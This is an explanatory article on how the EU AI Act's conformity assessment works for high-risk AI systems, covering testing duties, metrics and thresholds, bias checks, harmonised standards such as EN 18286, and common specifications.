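# Conformity assessment of AI systems when the law prescribes no test method

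## What is conformity assessment, and what does the AI Act apply it to?

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that something, such as a toy, a lift, a laboratory or a piece of software, meets the requirements that apply to it. Those requirements can come from a law, a standard or a technical specification. In the European Union, the term is used mainly in product law, which requires manufacturers of many kinds of goods to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, extends the practice to "high-risk" AI systems, which could do serious harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

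### The product-safety model

The Act follows the New Legislative Framework, a template for product law that the EU drew up in 2008. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) trace how the Act grew out of this framework. They work at the German Accreditation Body, the public authority that checks the competence of testing and certification firms in Germany.

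Under this model the legislator writes only "essential requirements", which describe a result. A law might require that a machine not injure its operator, for example, and leave the design of the guard to engineers. European standards bodies then write technical standards that offer one way of reaching the result. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, lawyers call it a harmonised standard. A manufacturer who follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Manufacturers may use another method, but then they have to show themselves that the product meets the requirements.

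When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking found on phone chargers and teddy bears. Public authorities are mostly involved afterwards, when they check goods already on the market and can order a company to correct or withdraw them.

The CE marking is the manufacturer's own declaration, though shoppers often take it for an official seal of approval. For many ordinary products, nobody outside the company looks at the evidence before the sale, but the law requires an independent body to be involved for more dangerous ones. The 2008 framework gives legislators eight families of procedures to choose from, lettered A to H. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the two European standards organisations that are also writing the AI standards, sets out all of them. In module A, the manufacturer alone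 checks design and production. In module H1, near the other end of the range, an outside body assesses the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design.

### The definition, and the seven requirements behind it

For AI, the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, defines conformity assessment in Article 3(20) as "the process of demonstrating whether the requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 "have been fulfilled". The assessment covers only those requirements, so it excludes, for instance, the Act's duty to label deepfakes and its rules for the large general-purpose models on which many AI products run. The word "whether" means that an assessment can find that a system fails.

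Section 2 runs from Article 8 to Article 15. Article 8 is the general duty to comply, and the other seven hold the substance, which Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, treat as a sequence of questions for the provider to answer. In a line each:

- **Article 9, risk management:** the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces the system's risks throughout its life.
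- **Article 10, data:** training, validation and testing data meet quality criteria, and the provider looks for harmful bias and corrects it.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** the provider keeps a file that demonstrates how the system complies.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** the system can log events automatically while it runs.
- **Article 13, transparency:** the organisation using the system receives enough information to understand its output and use it properly.
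- **Article 14, human oversight:** people can supervise the system while it is in use and step in.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** the system reaches an appropriate level of each and holds it.

An assessor can check some of these requirements by inspection, such as whether the system keeps logs. Accuracy, robustness and freedom from bias must be tested, and the Act mostly leaves the choice of test to the provider.

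### Which systems are high-risk

Most AI systems never go through a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, describes four levels of risk, from banned to practically unregulated, and only high-risk systems must undergo the assessment. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

One route to high-risk classification depends on what the AI system is used for. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI can do serious damage to people's lives or rights, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. A simple statistical model and a large language model are both high-risk if an employer uses either one to decide whom to interview.

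An exemption covers systems that do not pose a significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only improve work that a person has already finished. A program that converts CVs into a common layout might qualify, but one that ranks applicants could hardly qualify, because the recruiter acts on the ranking. A provider who relies on this exemption must still document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database.

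The other route goes through the older EU product laws listed in Annex I, which cover goods such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk on this route if it meets two conditions. It must be such a product, or a safety component of one, and the older law must require a third party to assess that product before sale. A program that looks for tumours in scans meets both conditions. It is itself a medical device, and CEN-CENELEC note that most devices that are or contain software now fall into classes for which the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

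In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly to narrow this second route. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone.

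The same regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies directly, to Section B, where it mostly does not. Section B also covers cars and aircraft. The EU instead writes matching requirements into the product laws for Section B, and the Commission must have those for machinery in application by 2 August 2028. Medical AI remains on the high-risk list for now, but a similar change is possible. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The proposal's stated aim is to lighten the burden on device manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025). Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación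 de los reglamentos* (2026).

Jacobs and colleagues stress a drawback of tying the second route to older laws. Those laws sorted products by the dangers known when they were written, so adding AI to a product can raise its risk without moving it into a stricter class. Their strongest example is custom-made medical software that helps doctors make decisions where a mistake may kill. Device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment unless they are implants. The software therefore fails the second condition and is not high-risk under the AI Act. Device law arguably protects patients by other means in these cases, but according to the AI Act's preamble, the older laws do not deal with risks specific to AI, so those other means may miss exactly the faults at issue. The gap appears to exist in the legal text, but it is unclear how many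 products fall into it.

### Who does what

The **provider** of an AI system is responsible for its conformity assessment. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that commissions a ranking tool from contractors and sells it under its own brand is the provider, even if none of its staff wrote any code. The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as an employer that runs job applications through the ranking tool. One organisation can be both, as when a bank builds a recruitment tool for its own personnel department.

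Depending on the system, either the provider does the assessment internally, by examining its own evidence, or a third party does it. According to the Portuguese government's page *Certification and Conformity Assessment*, internal assessment is the general rule for systems outside product law and ends with the provider's declaration of conformity.

The third party is a **notified body**, an independent organisation that a member state has designated and reported ("notified") to the Commission. Notified bodies are mostly private, and they work under contract to the companies they assess, an arrangement legal scholars have criticised for years. The usual safeguard is accreditation, in which a national authority checks that the body is competent and impartial.

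Once a system is on the market, a **market surveillance authority** in each country checks it and enforces the rules. The European Parliament and Council gave the **AI Office**, which is part of the European Commission, sole charge of AI built into the very largest online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. A model developer that sells its own applicant-ranking tool would answer to the AI Office, while a software house that builds a similar tool on someone else's model would answer to its national authority. Systems in Annex I products stay with the national authorities regardless of who made the model.

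### Certifying an organisation and assessing a system

Companies that sell AI increasingly advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. A "management system" here is an organisation's set of policies, responsibilities and procedures, not software. An auditor examines how the company runs its AI work and, if satisfied, certifies the company.

A conformity assessment under the AI Act checks whether a particular high-risk system meets the requirements in Section 2. Suppose a certified company sells two tools for ranking job applicants, and one of them marks down people who took time off to raise children. The certificate covers the company, so it is valid despite the fault. It gives a buyer some reason to expect that the company has a procedure for finding such faults, but it doesn't show whether anyone found this one.

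Accreditation practice makes the same distinction. Bodies that audit management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, and bodies that certify products follow ISO/IEC 17065. The association of Europe's accreditation authorities recommends ISO/IEC 17065 for notified bodies that follow the Act's own third-party procedure. Jacobs and colleagues report that it does so because the procedure includes an examination of the technical documentation as well as an audit of the provider's quality management.

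The two kinds of check overlap. Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system, with procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, and the Act's own procedures include an assessment of that quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of the older product procedures include no such audit, so an AI component inside a piece of radio equipment, for example, might pass without anyone examining its maker's quality management. The July 2026 amendment has since largely fixed this by making an assessment of the Article 17 system compulsory for products in Section A of Annex I too, though this assessment does not replace evidence about the AI system itself.

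### When the rules apply, and where the evidence comes from

No provider has yet had to complete a conformity assessment under the AI Act. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to **2 December 2027**, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to **2 August 2028**. Its recitals mainly cite delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that were to supervise the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing by its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest as still under development.

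Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply do not need a conformity assessment unless their design later changes significantly. For example, a ranking tool first sold in November 2027 may stay on sale without one, as may later copies of the same model, as long as the design stays substantially the same. But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

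Information about how the procedure works in practice therefore has to come largely from trials and older product law. Some trials take place in regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Every member state must have access to a working sandbox by 2 August 2027. There is also non-binding guidance, such as the conformity assessment guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which is meant as a stopgap until the harmonised standards arrive.

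Among products covered by older law, medical software is probably the closest to AI systems. Under the EU's former device directives, software manufacturers could in principle choose a procedure based on checks of the product itself. According to CEN-CENELEC, notified bodies expected them to have their full quality system audited as well, because software cannot be tested exhaustively and checks on the finished product gave too little assurance. The current device regulations no longer require this combination, but CEN-CENELEC knows of no software manufacturer that has chosen the product-check route. This evidence comes from practitioners rather than a survey, but it fits what one would expect of AI systems, whose possible inputs are even harder to cover.

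The experience is less useful for systems like the applicant-ranking tool. Device assessors have spent decades judging whether products will injure patients, but whether a ranking treats applicants fairly is a question of fundamental rights, which product law has rarely covered.

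## Does the AI Act say how a high-risk system must be tested?

The AI Act requires providers to test every high-risk system before release and to set the pass mark beforehand, but it doesn't name any test they must run. The main rules are in Article 9, on risk management, and Articles 8, 10 and 15 add to them. The amendment of July 2026 changed these rules little. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the testing rules in Articles 8, 9 and 15 unchanged and one paragraph of Article 10 moved elsewhere.

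### Testing before release

Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk systems to find out which measures would best reduce the risks, and to make sure that the systems perform consistently and meet all the requirements in Section 2. The second purpose is broad because Section 2 includes human oversight. The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants would arguably have to test both how good the rankings are and whether recruiters can spot and overrule a bad one.

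Article 9(8) requires providers to test during development "as appropriate" and in any event before release. They must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric is a measure of performance, such as the share of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) that a program finds in photographs of moles. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a limit on how often the system may go wrong. A provider might decide that the program must find at least 95% of melanomas.

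Even a threshold this simple leaves room for argument, because a test covers only a sample of cases. If the program finds 97 of 100 melanomas, its true rate could plausibly lie between about 91% and 99% by a standard statistical calculation, so the provider can't be confident that it is above 95%. If the program finds 970 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 96% to 98%, and the doubt largely disappears. Article 9 sets no minimum sample size and doesn't require providers to calculate such a range, so a provider could report 97% and a pass in both cases.

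Setting the threshold before the test keeps a provider from declaring whatever score it gets to be good enough. But the provider chooses the threshold, and Article 9 doesn't require it to show anyone the figure before the test. Article 9 also doesn't limit how often a provider may fail, adjust the system and try again.

Article 3 offers some protection here by distinguishing testing data, which are for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the expected performance, from validation data, which developers use to tune a system. A provider who adjusts a system twenty times after looking at results on the same test set has in effect tuned the system to that set, and could hardly call the next result independent.

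### Data and bias

Under Article 10, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also reflect the place and setting in which people will use the system. A provider who sells a ranking tool to Finnish employers after testing it only on Spanish CVs would have trouble meeting this rule. The provider has to decide how many Finnish CVs would be enough and defend that number.

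The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of fairness. A provider might compare the shares of women and men whom the tool recommends, or how often it rejects well-qualified women and well-qualified men, and the same tool can pass one comparison and fail the other.

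This examination concerns the data, but the harm to applicants comes from the tool's output. Article 9 is a clearer basis for a duty to test the output for discrimination, because it requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights.

To test whether a tool disadvantages people with a disability or of a certain ethnicity, a provider often needs data on those traits, which EU data protection law closely protects. The AI Act contains an exception for this purpose, which the July 2026 amendment moved from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending regulation by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the conditions. Providers may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They may not give other parties access, and they must delete the data once they have corrected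 the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions protect the people in the dataset, but they may make it hard for an outsider to repeat the bias test later.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For robustness, systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. For cybersecurity, Article 15(5) lists kinds of attack that providers should guard against where appropriate, such as tampering with training data or feeding the system inputs designed to fool it. The list indicates which kinds of attack to test for, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how skilled the attackers should be.

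Under the July 2026 amendment, a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. This rule doesn't cover accuracy or robustness.

Providers must state in the instructions for use which accuracy metrics they used and what levels the system reached. Article 13 also requires them to describe any known circumstances that could lower the expected level and, when appropriate, to report how the system performs for particular groups of people. Recital 74 of the Act's preamble urges providers to give this information clearly and without misleading statements. An employer can therefore see how a ranking tool scored, but may find it hard to compare two tools if their makers used different metrics.

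Put together, the articles settle that testing happens and leave most of its content to the provider:

| Matter | What the Act fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Every high-risk system needs testing (Article 9(6)) | Which tests to run, and how many |
| Timing | During development as appropriate, and always before release (Article 9(8)) | The schedule, which must be in the quality management system (Article 17) |
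| Pass mark | Metrics and thresholds set beforehand and suited to the intended purpose (Article 9(8)) | The metric and the threshold value |
| Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting (Article 10) | The dataset and the sample size |
| Bias | An examination of the data, and measures against any bias found (Article 10) | The measure of fairness, and the largest acceptable gap between groups |
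| Conditions and tools | Real-world testing is allowed but optional (Article 9(7)) | Laboratory or real-world testing, and the software |
| Tester | No rule in Article 9 | Own staff, a contractor or an independent laboratory |
| Records | Results in the technical documentation; accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use (Articles 11, 13 and 15) | How to justify the metrics |

An authority can still challenge the provider's decisions, for example by finding that a metric was unsuitable or a sample too small, and the provider then has to defend its choice. If a provider doesn't fully apply the harmonised standards, or its system raises matters they don't cover, Article 17 also requires the provider to set out the means it will use instead.

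Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where older EU product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 may then apply only in part to AI in products under those laws, which could shorten the left side of the table.

### Why the law leaves the method open

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) traces product law's practice of prescribing results rather than methods to the Commission's guide to product rules, and applies it to Article 15. The researchers, who work in law and computing, mostly at Maastricht University, explain that this practice is meant to keep laws technology-neutral and useful for longer.

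This reasoning is somewhat persuasive for AI, because the same articles have to cover both cancer detection and exam marking, and no single metric suits both. A list of tests written into the Act in 2024 might also have been out of date before the first provider had to use it in December 2027.

However, according to the same guide, the wording should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance even without a standard. A lift maker and an inspector can agree that a lift must not fall, even if they disagree about cables and brakes. "Appropriate accuracy" is harder to agree on, because nobody can state the required result without first choosing how to measure it. The legislators left the choice of method, including the metric, to providers, who therefore also decide part of the requirement itself.

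The need for flexibility doesn't explain every gap. Articles 9 and 15 don't require providers to report the uncertainty of their test results, though such a rule would suit an exam-marking program as well as a melanoma detector and would not become outdated quickly. Flexibility is a strong reason not to set one pass mark for all systems, but a much weaker reason to leave out general rules of good testing.

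### The choices behind "appropriate accuracy"

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all answers that a system gets right. Article 15 uses the word more broadly to mean how well the system performs its intended task. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why the narrow meaning would be inadequate with the example of a skin cancer app whose claimed accuracy was 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that a program that called every mole harmless could score about as well.

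Suppose a provider tests three programs on 100,000 moles, of which 200 are melanomas. "Recall" is the share of melanomas that a program finds, and "precision" is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Program | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (calls every mole harmless) | 0 | 0 | 99.8% | 0% | none (no alarms) |
| B | 190 | 5,000 | 95.0% | 95% | 3.7% |
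| C | 140 | 1,000 | 98.9% | 70% | 12.3% |

Program A is useless despite having the highest accuracy. The choice between B and C depends on how bad each kind of error is. B misses 50 fewer melanomas than C (10 rather than 60) but raises 4,000 more false alarms, each of which may mean a needless examination and a frightened patient. If one missed melanoma is as bad as *U* false alarms, B does less harm when *U* is above 80 (4,000 divided by 50). Testing cannot determine *U*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service is itself ethically controversial.

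A combined score can hide this judgement. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, is 0.07 for B and 0.21 for C, so a provider who relies on it will choose C, perhaps without considering whether 50 more missed cancers are acceptable. The paper therefore favours reporting the separate metrics and the reasons for the balance between them.

The choice of test data matters just as much. Melanoma can look different in different populations, so a score from a test with few dark-skinned patients may not hold for them. Developers often try to keep the proportions of traits such as sex, ethnicity and diagnosis the same in their training and test sets, but they may not have enough cases to do this for several traits at once. A test set can then have the right proportion of women and of Black patients but too few Black women to reveal a fault that affects them. If some photographs of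 a patient are in the training data and others are in the test data, the score may also be a poor guide to how the program will do with new patients.

The provider then has to decide what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a general practitioner notices something suspicious. A program that replaces the dermatologists would have to outperform them, but one that only assists the general practitioners might be acceptable with a lower score. The software and its test results could be identical in both cases, which is the paper's best argument that uniform thresholds cannot work. The argument doesn't rule out a threshold for one narrowly defined use, such as replacing dermatologists in the yearly examinations.

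The paper analyses a single use in depth and doesn't survey what providers do. Its example is also one of the easier ones to test, because experts can label each mole as malignant or benign and developers can compare the program's answers with those labels. A tool that ranks job applicants has no such reference. If its provider treats past hiring decisions as the right answers, the tool can score well by repeating any prejudice in those decisions.

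Still, the word "appropriate" has some meaning. Articles 8 and 9 tie it to the system's intended purpose, and Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Program A would fail under any interpretation. The Act doesn't specify who judges this. In practice the provider judges first, an assessor or authority may disagree, and the courts make the final decision. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote, they knew of no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that clarified the required level.

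### Does "state of the art" tighten the rules over time?

Article 8 requires compliance with Section 2 "taking into account" the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. This could indirectly prescribe tests. Once most competent developers test image-recognition systems with blurred or distorted pictures, for example, a provider will need a good reason not to, even though the Act never mentions such a test. The duty to be "as resilient as possible" has a similar effect, since better techniques make more resilience possible.

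The wording limits the effect, though, because taking the state of the art into account is a weaker duty than following it, and "generally acknowledged" excludes methods that only a few research groups use. Where experts disagree, there may be no acknowledged practice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds, error rates and trade-offs, the matters on which the Act is least specific. The requirement will probably rule out outdated ways of splitting data or estimating uncertainty long before it determines how many missed melanomas are acceptable.

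It is also unclear how much stricter the rule becomes for systems already in use. Providers have to review their risk management regularly, so they can't simply ignore new knowledge. But they need a new conformity assessment only if they substantially modify the system, and progress elsewhere in the field doesn't count as a modification. Suppose a much better bias test becomes common in 2029. A company that releases a ranking tool that year would have to take the test into account, while a competitor that has sold an unchanged tool since 2028 would not have to repeat its assessment. An authority might argue that the older tool no longer complies with Article 8. No court has ruled on this, because the requirements don't apply yet.

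### Official benchmarks and guidelines

Official benchmarks would make the state of the art easier to identify. Under Article 15(2), the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. This duty is light, since it has no deadline and doesn't require the Commission to produce or approve a benchmark itself. The preamble (Future of Life Institute online edition) suggests that the Commission work with metrology authorities, the bodies responsible for reliable measurement. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

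The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) reports that its Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies and identified nine reasons to be cautious about benchmarks. These include faults in how people design and apply benchmarks, as well as wider social and systemic problems. The review covered existing benchmarks that run on software without direct human involvement, so it doesn't prove that better ones are impossible. It does suggest that the Commission would be unwise to give legal weight to a popular benchmark without checking it first. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre have since co-written a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough, but the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) places that work under the separate rules for general-purpose models.

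Guidelines are further along, but they mostly cover which systems are high-risk. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain this, but the Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May, as Duball (2026) reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help a provider work out whether the requirements apply to its system, not how to test it. The target for the final version is the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

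*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the "practical application of the high-risk requirements" among the Commission's plans for 2026. No draft of these appears to have come out by late November. The Commission was then collecting comments on another item from the list, a template for deployers who must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives the closing date as 15 January 2027. Guidelines on the requirements could give providers worked examples of suitable metrics and thresholds, but they would probably not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes in its introduction that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

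## What do harmonised standards settle, and what follows when a provider does not use them?

Harmonised standards could fill many of the gaps in Articles 9, 10 and 15, and unlike guidelines, they carry a presumption of conformity. But the only one available by late October 2026 covers the provider's quality management, so a provider who follows it still has to decide how to test the system.

### How a standard gains legal effect

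A technical standard starts out as a private document that binds nobody. In February 2026 the European Commission described how such a document acquires legal effect, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The process has five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks one or more of the recognised European standards organisations to write standards on certain topics. It sent its first request on AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it in June 2025.
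2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of the two organisations, **JTC 21**, writes the drafts. It has existed since June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, through a national standards body. The national bodies then hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard if it passes.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard fulfils the request and protects people as well as the law demands.
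5. **Reference.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts only then.

The Commission follows the drafting closely but doesn't write any of the text. Seven of its officials are registered with JTC 21 as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that oversees the Act's implementation. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems that would keep a standard out of the Official Journal. The Commission can refuse a standard that doesn't match the law, but it considers that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that does. This matters for vague requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, which several quite different standards could match.

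The Official Journal prints a harmonised standard's number and title but not its text, which national standards bodies sell. In 2024, in a case brought by the non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must disclose them. A job applicant who suspects a ranking tool of bias should therefore be able to read the standard its provider followed without buying a copy.

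### What the presumption covers

Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. A provider who follows a standard on data quality still has to show by other means that recruiters can oversee the ranking tool. A provider who follows only part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements which that part covers.

An authority can also rebut the presumption. Suppose a provider fully follows a future standard on bias, and an authority then finds that the tool marks down people who took time off to raise children. The provider can't defend itself by saying it followed the standard, because Article 79, on systems that present a risk, lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of non-compliance. Following the standard still helps the provider, because the authority has to show a fault first. Without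 the standard, the provider would have had to defend its choice of test from the beginning.

A member state or the European Parliament can raise a formal objection to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

Using a standard is formally voluntary. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, notes that in practice standards can be the only way for a company to show that it complies with product safety law. This is less of a concern for most AI systems, because the Act lets their providers use the same assessment procedure with or without standards. It is a much greater concern for biometric systems and some regulated products.

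### The first standard, EN 18286

The quality management standard is EN 18286:2026. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that its reference was in the Official Journal, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es. The European Parliament's briefing, updated two days later, lists no other harmonised standard.

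EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for, among other things, examining, testing and validating a system before, during and after development. Providers must also specify how often they run the tests. A company that makes a ranking tool can meet this duty by naming who approves each metric, setting a timetable and deciding where to store the results.

These procedures don't determine whether the company tests the tool on 200 CVs or 20,000, or how large a gap between women and men it accepts. Two companies with equally good procedures could decide both points differently. Good procedures still provide some evidence, because a company that must record who approved a threshold and when will find it harder to change the threshold quietly after a bad result. But to judge whether the threshold was right, an assessor has to examine the system and its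 tests.

It is also not certain that EN 18286 can give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Article 40(1) gives the presumption for the requirements in Section 2, which a draft of the European Commission's standardisation request summarises as "Articles 9 to 15", but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless assumes that a standard can give a presumption for Article 17, and in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a sentence to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption for Section 3 too. A court would probably accept this reading, but the amendment left Article 40(1) unchanged.

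Companies that hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can't rely on it in place of a harmonised standard. The European Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its overall objective and concept of risk differ from those of the AI Act. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. In the Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm, and the harm from a ranking tool falls mainly on the applicants.

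### What the missing standards could settle

The standards most relevant to testing cover risk management, data, bias, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Parliament describes them as still under development.

Outsiders can't easily find out how far each draft has come or what it contains. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation publishes to help more groups take part in the work, notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies. The general public can comment on a draft only at the public enquiry.

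The best public evidence about the drafts comes from the European Commission, which had about a dozen officials review all of them in February 2025. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission doesn't say whether the requirements were too vague or too detailed, but its criteria suggest they were more likely too vague. JTC 21 has had well over a year to revise the drafts since then.

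Those criteria come from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC and will use again for the final assessment. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product meets the legal requirements. Its own requirements should concern the design and properties of the product rather than the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 fits that last criterion badly because it is a quality management standard, but it could hardly have been written otherwise, since Article 17 imposes a duty on the company.

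An accuracy standard for all high-risk systems will be difficult to write in a way that meets the first criterion, because no single metric suits them all. But the standard could prescribe good practice for any metric. For example, it could require providers to avoid splitting one patient's photographs between the training data and the test data, to report the uncertainty of each result, and to report results separately for groups such as dark-skinned women. Two assessors with the same file would probably agree on whether a provider had done these things.

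They might still disagree about how many missed melanomas are acceptable. To settle that too, JTC 21 would have to write a separate standard for every narrow use it wanted to cover. A general standard is therefore likely to specify how to measure performance long before it specifies how good the performance must be. Specifying the measurement alone would still be a considerable improvement on the present text of Article 15.

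For cybersecurity, providers may be able to go through the Cyber Resilience Act instead. The first European standard supporting that law came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But one standard is unlikely to cover every kind of product that contains high-risk AI.

Under the amended Article 40(2), the Commission must ask the standards organisations for further standards that cover both the AI Act and the older product laws, so that manufacturers of regulated products needn't test and document the same thing twice. In the preamble to their amendment, the European Parliament and Council envisage basing these joint standards on AI standards already in the Official Journal. If the organisations follow that approach, the joint standards can't be completed until the AI standards have been published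 there.

### Common specifications

Article 41 allows the Commission itself to write technical rules, called "common specifications", if two conditions are met. First, the standards organisations refused the Commission's request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that don't fit the request or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal contains no reference to standards covering the requirements in question, and none is expected within a reasonable period.

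CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the first condition holds for most of the requirements. Whether the second holds is debatable while JTC 21 is making progress. In February 2026 the European Commission had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and was considering guidance to bridge the gap, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Unlike common specifications, guidance wouldn't give a provider a presumption of conformity.

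Common specifications would also be harder to depart from than a harmonised standard. A provider who does not follow a harmonised standard has to show that its system meets the legal requirement, while one who does not follow common specifications must justify that its own solution meets the requirement to a level "at least equivalent" to those specifications.

Suppose a document calls for at least 1,000 test cases from each ethnic group, and a provider has used 300. If the document is a harmonised standard, the provider can argue that 300 cases were enough for "appropriate" accuracy in its particular use. An authority may well compare the test with the standard, but the legal question is still whether the accuracy is appropriate. If the document is a common specification, the provider must explain why its solution is as good as one tested on 1,000 cases. A better sampling method or a second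 source of evidence might justify the smaller test, but saving money would not.

This gives common specifications much of the force of a prescribed test, although they remain optional. It is also a reason to be cautious about writing them quickly, because every alternative would be judged against the chosen metric, even if it was a poor one. Article 41 limits this risk somewhat by requiring the Commission to repeal common specifications, in whole or in part, once a harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

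### The price of using one's own method

A provider who doesn't use a standard always has to explain its own solution in the technical documentation. Whether it must also pay for an outside assessment depends on the kind of system:

| Kind of system | Provider applies standards or common specifications covering all the requirements | Provider uses its own method |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics | Internal assessment | Internal assessment |
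| Biometric systems in Annex III | Choice of internal assessment or notified body | Notified body |
| Annex I products whose own law lets a maker who follows standards avoid a third party | That option remains, if the maker also follows standards for the product | Third party |
| Other Annex I products | Procedure in the product law | Procedure in the product law |

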